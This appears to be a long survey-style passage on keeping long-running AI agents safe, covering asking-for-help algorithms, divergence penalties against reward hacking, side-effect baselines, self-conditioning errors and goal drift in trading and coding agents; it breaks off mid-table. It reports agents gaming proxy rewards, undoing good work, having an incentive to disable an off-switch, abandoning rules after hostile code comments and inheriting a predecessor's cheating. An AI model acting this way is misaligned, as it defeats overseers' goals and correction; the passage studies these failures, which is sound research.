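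In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how few questions an agent can ask and still be safe. At each step, their agent either acts or asks a mentor, and each action has some chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of surviving the run is the product of the chances of surviving each step, so the agent cannot make up for a catastrophe by doing well afterward. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided it.

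The outlook is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes. The agent must also be able to tell how similar two situations are, and an action that was safe in one situation must be likely to be safe in a similar one. Under these conditions, Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm that needs no Bayesian inference. Before acting, the agent checks whether it has seen the mentor take the same action in a similar enough situation. If it hasn't, it asks the mentor. As T grows, both how often the agent asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor approach zero.

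In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended this to agents that must also earn reward. They describe their result as possibly the first formal proof that an agent can do well and become self-sufficient in an unknown environment that is never reset and where mistakes are permanent.

In this method, the threshold for asking depends on the horizon T. If n numbers describe a situation, the agent asks when the nearest relevant example is farther away than T^(−1/(n+1)). With n = 1, an agent preparing for 2,000 steps needs a threshold ten times smaller than one preparing for 20. A developer who kept a threshold that was safe on short tasks for long ones would lose the guarantee.

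The bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is barely slower than T when n is large. With n = 10, going from 20 steps to 2,000 multiplies this bound by about 81, compared with 100 for an agent that never learned. The bound on extra risk also contains a term that starts to fall only after about 3.6 billion steps. A coding agent's situation is its entire record, which would take far more than ten numbers to describe.

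Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of similarity between situations, which amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar ones, and that problem is still unsolved. They expect that the agent would ask far fewer questions if it started with a set of demonstrations, because it would no longer have to learn everything by asking. For a long job, those demonstrations would have to include the kinds of situations that arise late in a run, or the agent would have to ask about them then.

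## Similar actions that lead to different outcomes

Even with a per-step limit, two policies that make almost the same choice at every step can end up in very different situations if their small differences accumulate in the same direction.

### A slightly biased walk

Suppose the reference moves one place left or right along a line with equal probability, and the agent moves right 51% of the time. The KL divergence at each step is 0.0002 nats, a fiftieth of the limit in the earlier coding example. The agent's average position moves right by 0.02 places per step, while the random spread in its final position grows only with the square root of T, so the average shift eventually exceeds the spread.

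| Steps | Agent's average position | Spread (standard deviation) | Total KL (nats) | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 32 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 2 | 54 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 316 | 20 | about 2 × 10¹⁷ |

After 10 steps, an observer could not tell the agent from the reference. After 10,000 steps, the agent is at least 200 places to the right in about half of its runs, while the reference is that far right in about 2% of its runs.

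The drift depends on the environment as well as the bias. If something pulled the walker back by 1% of its distance from the start at every step, its average position would settle at 2, and a run of any length would look normal. A 10-step test could not distinguish this environment from the one without the pull.

### Comparing situations instead of actions

The occupancy measure describes where a policy goes as well as what it does there. It gives the probability that a step picked at random from a run finds the agent in situation s, taking action a. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that gives later steps less weight:

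μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

With γ = 0.999, this is the same as averaging over runs that have a 0.1% chance of ending after each step, and so last 1,000 steps on average. Two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same average reward per step, whatever the reward is.

Laidlaw and colleagues use this to analyze agents trained on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true reward, which the designers can't write down. They assume the two rewards have a correlation r > 0 over the situations the reference policy encounters and the actions it takes there. Elsewhere, the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong. They call it reward hacking when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

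Their guarantee measures each gain over the reference in standard deviations of that reward under the reference:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the agent's occupancy measure from the reference's. The proof uses the quantity "proxy minus r times true reward", which has a variance of 1 − r² under the reference. Replacing the reference's occupancy measure with the agent's can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So the proxy gain can exceed r times the true gain by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the result.

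If r is 0.6 and χ² is 0.25, the term to subtract is 0.4. By the same inequality, the proxy gain can't exceed √χ², or 0.5. The formula therefore guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain is above 0.4, and the guaranteed true gain is at most 0.17. The formula doesn't include the length of the run, but χ² can grow very quickly with length, as the biased walk shows. The guarantee also requires that the agent enter only situations the reference reaches.

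Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action probabilities can give a similar guarantee. In their example, some runs start in a good situation, and at each step the agent either stays or moves permanently to a bad one. The bad situation has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. With γ = 0.999, the reference policy moves with probability 0.1% at each step and the agent with probability 0.2%. Their KL divergence is under 0.0004 nats per step, but the share of these runs spent in the good situation falls from a half to a third. For any penalty strength, the agent can gain from this difference if the horizon is long enough. A limit on total divergence over the whole run would hardly help either, because the total is only about 0.13 nats per run at any long horizon.

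### Tests in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on flawed proxies in five simulated environments. In one, the agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy gives the most weight to the cost of insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time than the reference policy would is taking similar actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

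In the traffic environment, the proxy is the average speed of all cars, and an agent can raise it by parking on a highway on-ramp so that nobody merges. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdowns. In a small grid game, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can instead stand in a sprinkler that makes them all look watered. The last environment involves training a chatbot with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

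The table shows each method's median true reward over five training runs at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Action KL penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
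| Action χ² penalty | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Occupancy KL penalty | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Occupancy χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

The result is clearest in the glucose environment, where neither action penalty improved on the reference, but the occupancy χ² penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the reference and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic environment, the same penalty closed only about 11% of the gap. A version that compared only situations did better there, but its χ² form barely improved on the reference in the traffic environment.

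The chatbot has no separate occupancy results because the two kinds of penalty coincide for plain text. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the divergences at each token. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ once language models use tools, but that depends on how developers define a situation. If a coding agent's situation is its entire record, only one sequence of actions leads to it, the environment's probabilities cancel as they do in the chain rule, and the penalties still coincide. To benefit from an occupancy penalty, developers would need a coarser description, such as which files have changed and which services are running, and would have to decide which differences to ignore.

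Designers can't calculate occupancy measures directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the ratio between the agent's and the reference's with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the agent's situations from the reference's. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that agents trained this way still entered situations the reference never reached, because the discriminator had too little training. Training the discriminator more substantially reduced this problem. They found no such situations in the pandemic and glucose environments, but they warn that the discriminator may have missed rare ones. They also note that the earlier comparison used the true reward to choose the penalty strength, which designers could not do in practice.

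Liu and colleagues train the agent against the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. This gives a tighter guarantee:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

In the example with r = 0.6 and χ² = 0.25, the best guaranteed gain rises from 0.17 to 0.30. The proxy gain must still exceed 0.4 before either formula guarantees any improvement.

### When no penalty strength works

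The penalty strength, λ, must be low enough that a real improvement outscores the reference after the penalty, and high enough that it also outscores hacking. Suppose the reference scores 10 on the proxy, a genuinely better policy scores 14 and a hacking policy scores 30. If the better policy is at distance 2 from the reference and the hacking policy at distance 4, λ must be below 2 for the better policy to outscore the reference and above 8 for it to outscore the hacking policy, so no value works. If the hacking policy were at distance 12, any λ between 1.6 and 2 would work.

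In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) checked whether any λ would work in four grid games. For each of ten training runs, they used occupancy penalties based on KL and on the square root of χ² to compare a safe reference policy, a policy trained on the true reward and a policy trained on the flawed one.

When the policies chose actions at random in proportion to how promising they looked, a workable λ existed in every run of Absent Supervisor and in no run of the other three games. When the policies took the most promising action 95% of the time, a workable λ existed in 40% to 60% of runs in two games, in at most 30% of runs in Tomato Watering, and in no run of Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch makes worthless rocks earn a large reward.

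This is good evidence that a distance penalty can be unable to exclude a hack without also excluding the best behavior, because the hack is too close to the reference or too well rewarded. It is weaker evidence that such penalties fail in training, because Opryshko and colleagues scored finished policies and did not train any with the penalty. Training with it might have produced a compromise policy that did better than the reference without hacking.

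The choice of reference may also explain why the tomato results differ. Laidlaw and colleagues used a policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added, so the best policy was close to their reference. Opryshko and colleagues used a policy with limited training in a version of the game without the misleading feature. An agent on a long, unfamiliar job is probably closer to the second case, since good solutions may be very different from anything its reference does.

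Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the experiences an agent learns from. Before the agent learns from a new experience, their method forecasts the policies that would result with and without it. It discards the experience if the current reward estimate rates the policy with it lower. In their tasks, this performed as well as training on the true reward, but it needs initial data that contains no reward hacking.

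Language models also do badly at some grid games, even though the games are tiny. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models on text versions in runs of up to 50 steps. In Tomato Watering, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. The gap was smaller in a box-pushing game that tests for side effects, where it averaged 41.2 on the visible reward and 34.8 on the hidden measure. The prompts did not explain the goals, so some of these gaps may have arisen because the models misunderstood the task. Çağatan and Zhao did not test distance penalties.

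### What the reference would do from here

Per-step limits also don't measure how far a run has already drifted, and this problem grows with the drift. The limits are based on a comparison between the agent's behavior and what the reference would do given the agent's own record. In the biased walk, a reference placed at position 200 still moves left or right with equal probability and has no tendency to return to the start. The agent's divergence at that position is therefore 0.0002 nats per step, the same as at the beginning.

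Suppose the coding agent has moved half the billing code into a shared library by step 300. A competent programmer who took over then might well keep using the library. The agent's divergence from then on could be zero, even though no programmer would have moved the code. To measure how far the agent has strayed, developers would have to compare the project with what the reference would have produced by step 300 from the same starting point. An occupancy penalty makes this kind of comparison on average, because it uses the reference's own runs.

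Researchers on side effects, meaning unnecessary changes that an agent makes to its surroundings, have studied the same choice. A side-effect penalty subtracts from the reward some measure of the difference between the current state of the world and a baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three baselines:

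- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing at its last step, after acting as it did until then.

The starting state is the simplest baseline, but the world changes even when the agent does nothing. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' games, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. Agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be an irreversible change. A coding agent with the same penalty would have a reason to undo its colleagues' commits. They may make no commits during a 20-step job, but could make hundreds during one that lasts several days.

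### Undoing good work

The inaction baseline removes that incentive, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it introduces another, called offsetting. In a second game, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase soon breaks in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every step after that. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with most versions of this penalty rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

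A longer run strengthens this incentive. Suppose the vase would have broken at step 5, the agent receives a penalty of 0.01 for each step after that while the vase is intact, and the effort of putting it back is equivalent to a penalty of 1. In a 20-step run, putting the vase back avoids a penalty of only 0.15, so the agent leaves it alone. In a 2,000-step run, putting it back avoids a penalty of about 20, so the agent does it.

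Stepwise inaction avoids the problem by penalizing each change once, when the agent makes it. After the agent rescues the vase, the vase is intact in the baseline world too.

### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline covers only the latest step, so a penalty based on it can leave out delayed consequences. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives an example with an off-switch. The paper's penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Suppose the only other goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 point per step, with a discount factor of 0.996. Staying on forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250 points. The agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps.

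Disabling the switch at the first step secures the 250 points. Doing nothing at the first step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore only 1. If the agent did nothing at every step, it would be shut down and get 0, so a penalty that reflected the consequences would be 250.

Turner and colleagues correct this with rollouts, which simulate several idle steps after the agent either takes the action or does nothing. In one simulation the agent is still on, and in the other it is off. The table shows which baselines gave the desired behavior in three of their grid games. Rows not marked "alone" used simulations up to step 9.

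| Baseline | Doesn't interfere with a moving pallet | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Leaves the off-switch working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | no | yes | no |
| Inaction | yes | no | yes |
| Stepwise inaction alone | yes | yes | no |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | yes | yes | yes |

Krakovna and colleagues got a different result in their own version of the off-switch game, where agents with the starting-state baseline left the switch working.

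Designers can also set a rollout's horizon too short. If the script that changes files outside the billing folder first runs 1,000 steps after the coding agent writes it, the damage won't appear in a nine-step rollout. Krakovna and colleagues' version compares the simulated worlds at every future step but gives distant steps less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, damage that begins 1,000 steps later counts about 0.004% as much as immediate damage. Looking further ahead requires a simulator that stays accurate for longer, and the agents in both papers had perfect simulators.

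Doing nothing is also not always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driver does nothing at any moment. If the penalty is measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to it. A coding agent halfway through a database migration is in a similar position. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define one for tasks in general. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) also measures from a default action in the current situation, but adjusts the penalty's strength during deployment, raising it after violations and lowering it after safe actions.

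A per-step KL limit closely resembles the stepwise baseline without rollouts, except that it compares the agent with the reference policy instead of with doing nothing. It gives the agent no reason to undo its good work, but it does not penalize an action for its delayed effects unless the reference policy would already have avoided that action. An occupancy penalty is closer to the inaction baseline because it compares the agent with runs in which the reference policy acted from the start, so it might encourage offsetting. If the coding agent fixed a fault that the reference policy always leaves in place, the repaired system would count as unfamiliar at every later step, and the agent could reduce the penalty by putting the fault back. None of these papers tests whether an occupancy penalty has this effect.

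## Drift as the agent's own history fills its context

A language model's weights don't change during a run, so if the coding agent behaves differently at step 1,500 than at step 15, the cause must be chance, a change in the work, or its context, the text it can see when it chooses its next action. That text is mostly instructions early in a run, but by step 1,500 it is mostly the agent's own earlier actions and their results. In the silent-teacher experiment, a few silent turns made even the untuned model predict more silence. An optimizer had produced those turns, but accidental deviations might have the same effect.

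### Errors that make further errors likelier

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this on a task so simple that a model was unlikely to fail for lack of knowledge or planning. The model received a dictionary that paired common English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it got one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

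Of the seven models, all but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake could not by itself lower later scores. The models were getting worse at the individual steps, in addition to carrying earlier errors forward.

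Accuracy could have fallen because the record grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when the record had no errors, so length mattered. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

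To illustrate self-conditioning, suppose the coding agent's chance of an outside edit is 0.1% at the first step, and at each later step is 0.1% plus 0.9 times the share of earlier steps that were outside edits. The 0.9 is invented. The chance of at least one outside edit is the same as in the earlier example with a constant rate, because the feedback starts only after the first one. But the expected number of outside edits in a 2,000-step run rises from 2 to about 11. The same 2,000 steps split into a hundred separate 20-step runs would produce about 6. A short test can miss self-conditioning because 98% of the 20-step runs contain no outside edit for the agent to imitate.

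Larger models coped better with long tasks, but not with errors in their own history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict likely text. After a history full of mistakes, another mistake is likely to follow, and larger models are better at predicting what is likely.

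Qwen3 models trained to think before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right instead of continuing a pattern, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the record, so they approached each turn afresh. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy.

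Adding numbers is very different from staying inside a billing folder. For a more realistic comparison, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and looked for agents that repeated or built on an earlier mistake. They found this in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store), and 48% on ALFWorld (the household tasks described earlier). These are rough estimates, since judging whether a step was wrong is often subjective, and an agent that repeats a mistake may not know what else to do.

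### What goes wrong late in a run

A fall in overall accuracy can hide very different changes in the skills a task needs. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored three skills separately over 400 steps. At each step, the model, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, received a record containing a code and two numbers. It had to write how many records it had received so far, add the two numbers, and flag any code it had seen before.

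The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either of two machines, but errors in flagging repeated codes became much more common. On one machine, among runs with no such error yet, the chance of making one at a given step rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The task had also become harder, because repeats of a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier could occur only late in a run, and there were more old codes to confuse with new ones. For codes that had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. So a rising error rate does not by itself show that an agent is getting worse at what it could do earlier.

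When Serval placed irrelevant text before each record, the model's count went wrong in all 20 runs. In another experiment, Serval added 10 to one of the model's earlier counts, and in all 20 runs the model carried the wrong count forward without correcting it. When every later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

Serval then combined the irrelevant text with the reminder. Over 200 steps, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. Neutral text of the same length did not help. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable, and in 5 of the 15 runs that needed one, the count was never right again. Repeating the task's rules before every record seemed to do harm. All eight runs that did this made an error in flagging repeats within 25 steps, though eight runs is a small sample. An accurate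 list of the files it has changed might therefore help the coding agent more than another copy of its instructions. However, the reminders in the experiment came from software that always had the right answer, and a real project may have no such source.

Other experiments support the idea that errors do more harm than extra text. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small coding models solved 6.1 percentage points fewer problems when they could see their own failed attempt than when they started over without it, while solved examples from other problems did no harm. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that mistakes in the context lowered performance by 10% to 62%, and that models became more susceptible as the number of bad turns grew. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), some models still did much worse on a number puzzle even after correctly judging a draft in their context to be wrong, while others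 partly recovered.

An agent can also learn from its mistakes within a run. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined agents that had recovered from one error and then made another. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of errors of a different type. An error that was corrected also gives the agent an example of correction, so the effect of a long history probably depends on whether the agent corrected the errors in it.

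### Why cleaning the record can backfire

If errors in the record cause more errors, one remedy is to remove them. Sinha and colleagues tried a sliding window, which shows the model only its most recent turns. Gemma3-12B then stayed accurate for longer, and smaller windows worked better. But their task, keeping a running total, suits this method unusually well because the model needs only the previous total and the next word. The coding agent, by contrast, needs its instructions and a record of what it has changed.

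Asking models to check their own totals worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Deleting an error from the record also leaves its effects in place. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents partway through planning tasks, after they had saved a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from that point. The new model got 51% of the next few items right when given an empty note, and 66% when given a note of the same length that described the mistake and gave the right value. Rewriting the record so that the agent appeared to have saved the right value lowered the share from 50% to 44%. The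 right value was visible in both cases, but the rewritten record made it look as if nothing needed fixing.

They also tested this with changes to a database. When the change had not been made, the completion rate was 28% after a message reporting success and 45% after one reporting failure. When the change had been made, the rates were 49% and 38%. Such mismatches also arise without editing. Of 1,074 planning runs that the original agents had declared finished, 393 contained a wrong value that the agent's own record showed as saved.

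If the coding agent has altered a shared library, removing that edit from its record could stop the agent from treating outside edits as normal, but the agent would then keep working without knowing that the library had changed.

### Competing goals in a trading simulation

Goal drift occurs when an agent's behavior moves away from the goal it was given. It can happen even when the agent is able to pursue that goal, unlike a wrong total, which is a failure of ability. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied goal drift in four now-old models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. One of its motivating examples was a coding agent that gradually starts to edit forbidden directories.

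Each agent managed a fund in a simulated stock market, where each step was a financial quarter. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, gave it the goal of either maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. With the stocks available, it had to choose between the two. During the run, it received news articles and emails from clients and staff that contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to adopt it.

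Arike and colleagues added up the money the agent put into stocks that fit its goal and divided by all the money it had available to invest. They made the same calculation for a baseline run of the same agent without the pressure:

drift through action = share invested in line with the goal in the baseline − the same share under pressure

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Negative scores count as zero.

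When the system prompt simply stated the goal, final drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. Better models were not always more faithful to the goal. With the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored above 0.9, while the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. A stronger prompt, with the phrase "one and only goal" and an instruction to ignore the other goal, greatly reduced drift in every model. The high scores therefore partly reflect ambiguity in the original prompt, since a fund manager told only to maximize profit might reasonably think that clients' concerns about pollution still matter.

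Even with the strong prompt, agents drifted again when they had to switch goals. Arike and colleagues told them to maximize profit first, as a means to an end, then switch to reducing emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted after it. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 of its runs with a goal switch, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens.

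The agents were worse at selling what they already held. A second score, drift through inaction, measured how much more of the portfolio was still in the wrong stocks at the end than in the baseline. It was consistently higher than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely the right stocks after the switch but kept many of the wrong ones. If this carries over to coding, an agent might stop making outside edits once it notices they are forbidden, but leave its earlier ones in place.

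### Distance from the instructions or a habit?

A longer first phase puts more text between the instructions and the agent's next action, but it also contains more examples of the agent pursuing the other goal. To test whether distance alone causes drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell, drift was much lower than with the original phase and rose only slightly as the message got longer.

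They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced all its own replies with meaningless strings. This time drift increased with the number of replies, and models that had drifted more in the original test generally drifted more here. Arike and colleagues conclude that the agents were matching patterns in their own earlier behavior. They acknowledge that the evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense also cannot call its trading tools, so it gets a high drift score without having adopted any other goal.

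They also had models continue each other's runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less after a first phase run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than after its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks after a first phase run by GPT-4o mini, which it had never done after its own. Most of these differences were too small to be statistically reliable, but a larger study built on the design.

### Taking over a run that has already drifted

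*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models. Over 30 steps of pressure against a clearly stated profit goal, none of the newer models drifted beyond minor fluctuations, though GPT-4o mini still did.

They changed the score to reflect the portfolio at a given moment:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

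Menon and colleagues' score is 0 for an agent that holds only the right stocks and 1 for one that holds only the wrong stocks, so an agent can recover fully. Suppose an agent spends ten equal budgets on the wrong stocks, then sells them all for what it paid and buys only the right stocks for the next ten quarters. If the baseline is perfect, the agent's final score would be 0 on this measure but still 0.33 on Arike and colleagues' cumulative measure.

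In the takeover test, GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted. A newer model then continued for 10 steps with GPT-4o mini's record in its context. Several models that had not drifted in their own runs adopted GPT-4o mini's drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

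A harder version combined a takeover with a change of goal. GPT-4o mini followed the temporary goal, this time low emissions, for 32 steps and then continued for 10 steps after it should have switched to profit. Of the models that took over at that point, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 steps. The others mostly invested new money correctly but did not sell the old stocks, although their instructions required them to use the whole budget. When the first phase lasted only 16 steps, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash also recovered. The longer history therefore made recovery harder, but it also contained twice as many steps spent on the temporary goal, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

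An agent's own history can have the same effect even when it contains no mistakes. In the goal reversal test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, as instructed. The researchers then changed the goal in the original system prompt to low emissions, without adding a message to announce the change. Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT and Gemini models generally switched.

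One possible explanation is that some models give too little weight to the system prompt. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt takes priority over later user messages. Menon and colleagues tested this explanation by giving models a system prompt with instructions to make a profit, immediately followed by a user message with instructions to keep emissions low.

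| Model | Recovers after the 30-step takeover | Recovers after the 32-step goal-switch takeover | Switches in the goal reversal test | Puts the system prompt above the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | yes | yes | yes | always |
| GPT-5-mini | yes | not consistently | yes | always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | partly | not consistently | yes | rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | no | not consistently | yes | rarely |
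| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | partly | not consistently | yes | more often than standard |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | not consistently | not consistently | no | rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | no | not consistently | no | next best after GPT |

How a model handles two conflicting instructions is only weakly linked to how it handles a long record of the wrong behavior, so a developer who tested only the first would learn little about the second. Qwen3-235B was better than the Gemini and Claude models at prioritizing the system prompt but did badly in every test with a misleading history. The Gemini models rarely prioritized it, yet they followed the edited prompt in the reversal test.

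Menon and colleagues also built a hospital simulation, in which agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to go by medical need. They measured drift as the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. Most models again resisted the pressure, this time over 45 steps, but standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. When models took over from GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Recovery may have been easier here because sorting a queue is simpler than rebalancing a portfolio. The agents can also reorder the whole queue at any step, whereas a fund manager has to undo earlier purchases.

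These results are good evidence that an agent that doesn't drift in its own runs may still fail to recover when it continues another agent's drifted run. They are weaker evidence of how often recovery fails, because the 30-step takeover used a single drifted run by GPT-4o mini and each trading experiment had only about ten runs per model.

### Which constraints coding agents abandon

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting much closer to the billing-folder example. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 worked on small software projects through OpenCode, an open-source coding tool. OpenCode adds a file of project instructions to the system prompt, and this file contained one strict rule. The agent handled 12 coding requests in random order, and after each one a program checked whether the agent had followed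 the rule.

The rules came in three opposing pairs. The first required the agent either to keep names and contact details when exporting user records or to anonymize them. The second required or forbade writing test passwords into the source code. The third required the agent either to recheck a user's login before every sensitive operation or to skip that check for speed. For each rule, the researchers ran the project ten times with ordinary code and ten times with code comments that argued against the rule. These comments ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that auditors had found a critical privacy breach.

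Agents mostly abandoned rules that conflicted with privacy or security. When comments urged privacy, GPT-5 mini at first followed the rule to export raw records but came to break it almost constantly, and Haiku 4.5 also drifted substantially. Both increasingly refused to write passwords into the code. GPT-5 mini's violations of the rule to skip login checks rose from zero to 100% by the ninth request, while Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. Pressure against privacy or security had little effect on GPT-5 mini or Haiku 4.5, but Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes deliberately exported personal data after comments argued that anonymizing it made the company's predictions less accurate.

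Some of these violations look like good judgment. An engineer told to export raw customer data who then finds a notice from the legal department forbidding it should probably stop and ask. But a comment in a file is not a reliable source of authority, because anyone who can edit the code could add one. Either way, the result is troubling as a measure of conservatism, because an agent that followed its instructions at the first request had stopped completely by the ninth.

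The rise in violations over time has more than one possible cause. The requests came in random order, so later ones were no harder on average. But by the ninth request the agent had seen more text, more hostile comments and perhaps more of its own violations. The runs without hostile comments help separate these possible causes. Most showed few violations, but GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly left out the required passwords even without pressure. A language model acting as judge found no sign that they had done so on purpose, so they may have become less reliable at following a detailed instruction.

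### Takeover tests on newer models

Models from late 2026 still have trouble when they take over a session from a model that misbehaved. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, gave models sessions in which a weaker model had already cheated on a test, endorsed misconduct or written a false record. The new model had to check the work, repair it and tell the team. Five leading models passed 81% of these tests on average, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves.

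| Model | Takeover tests passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84% |
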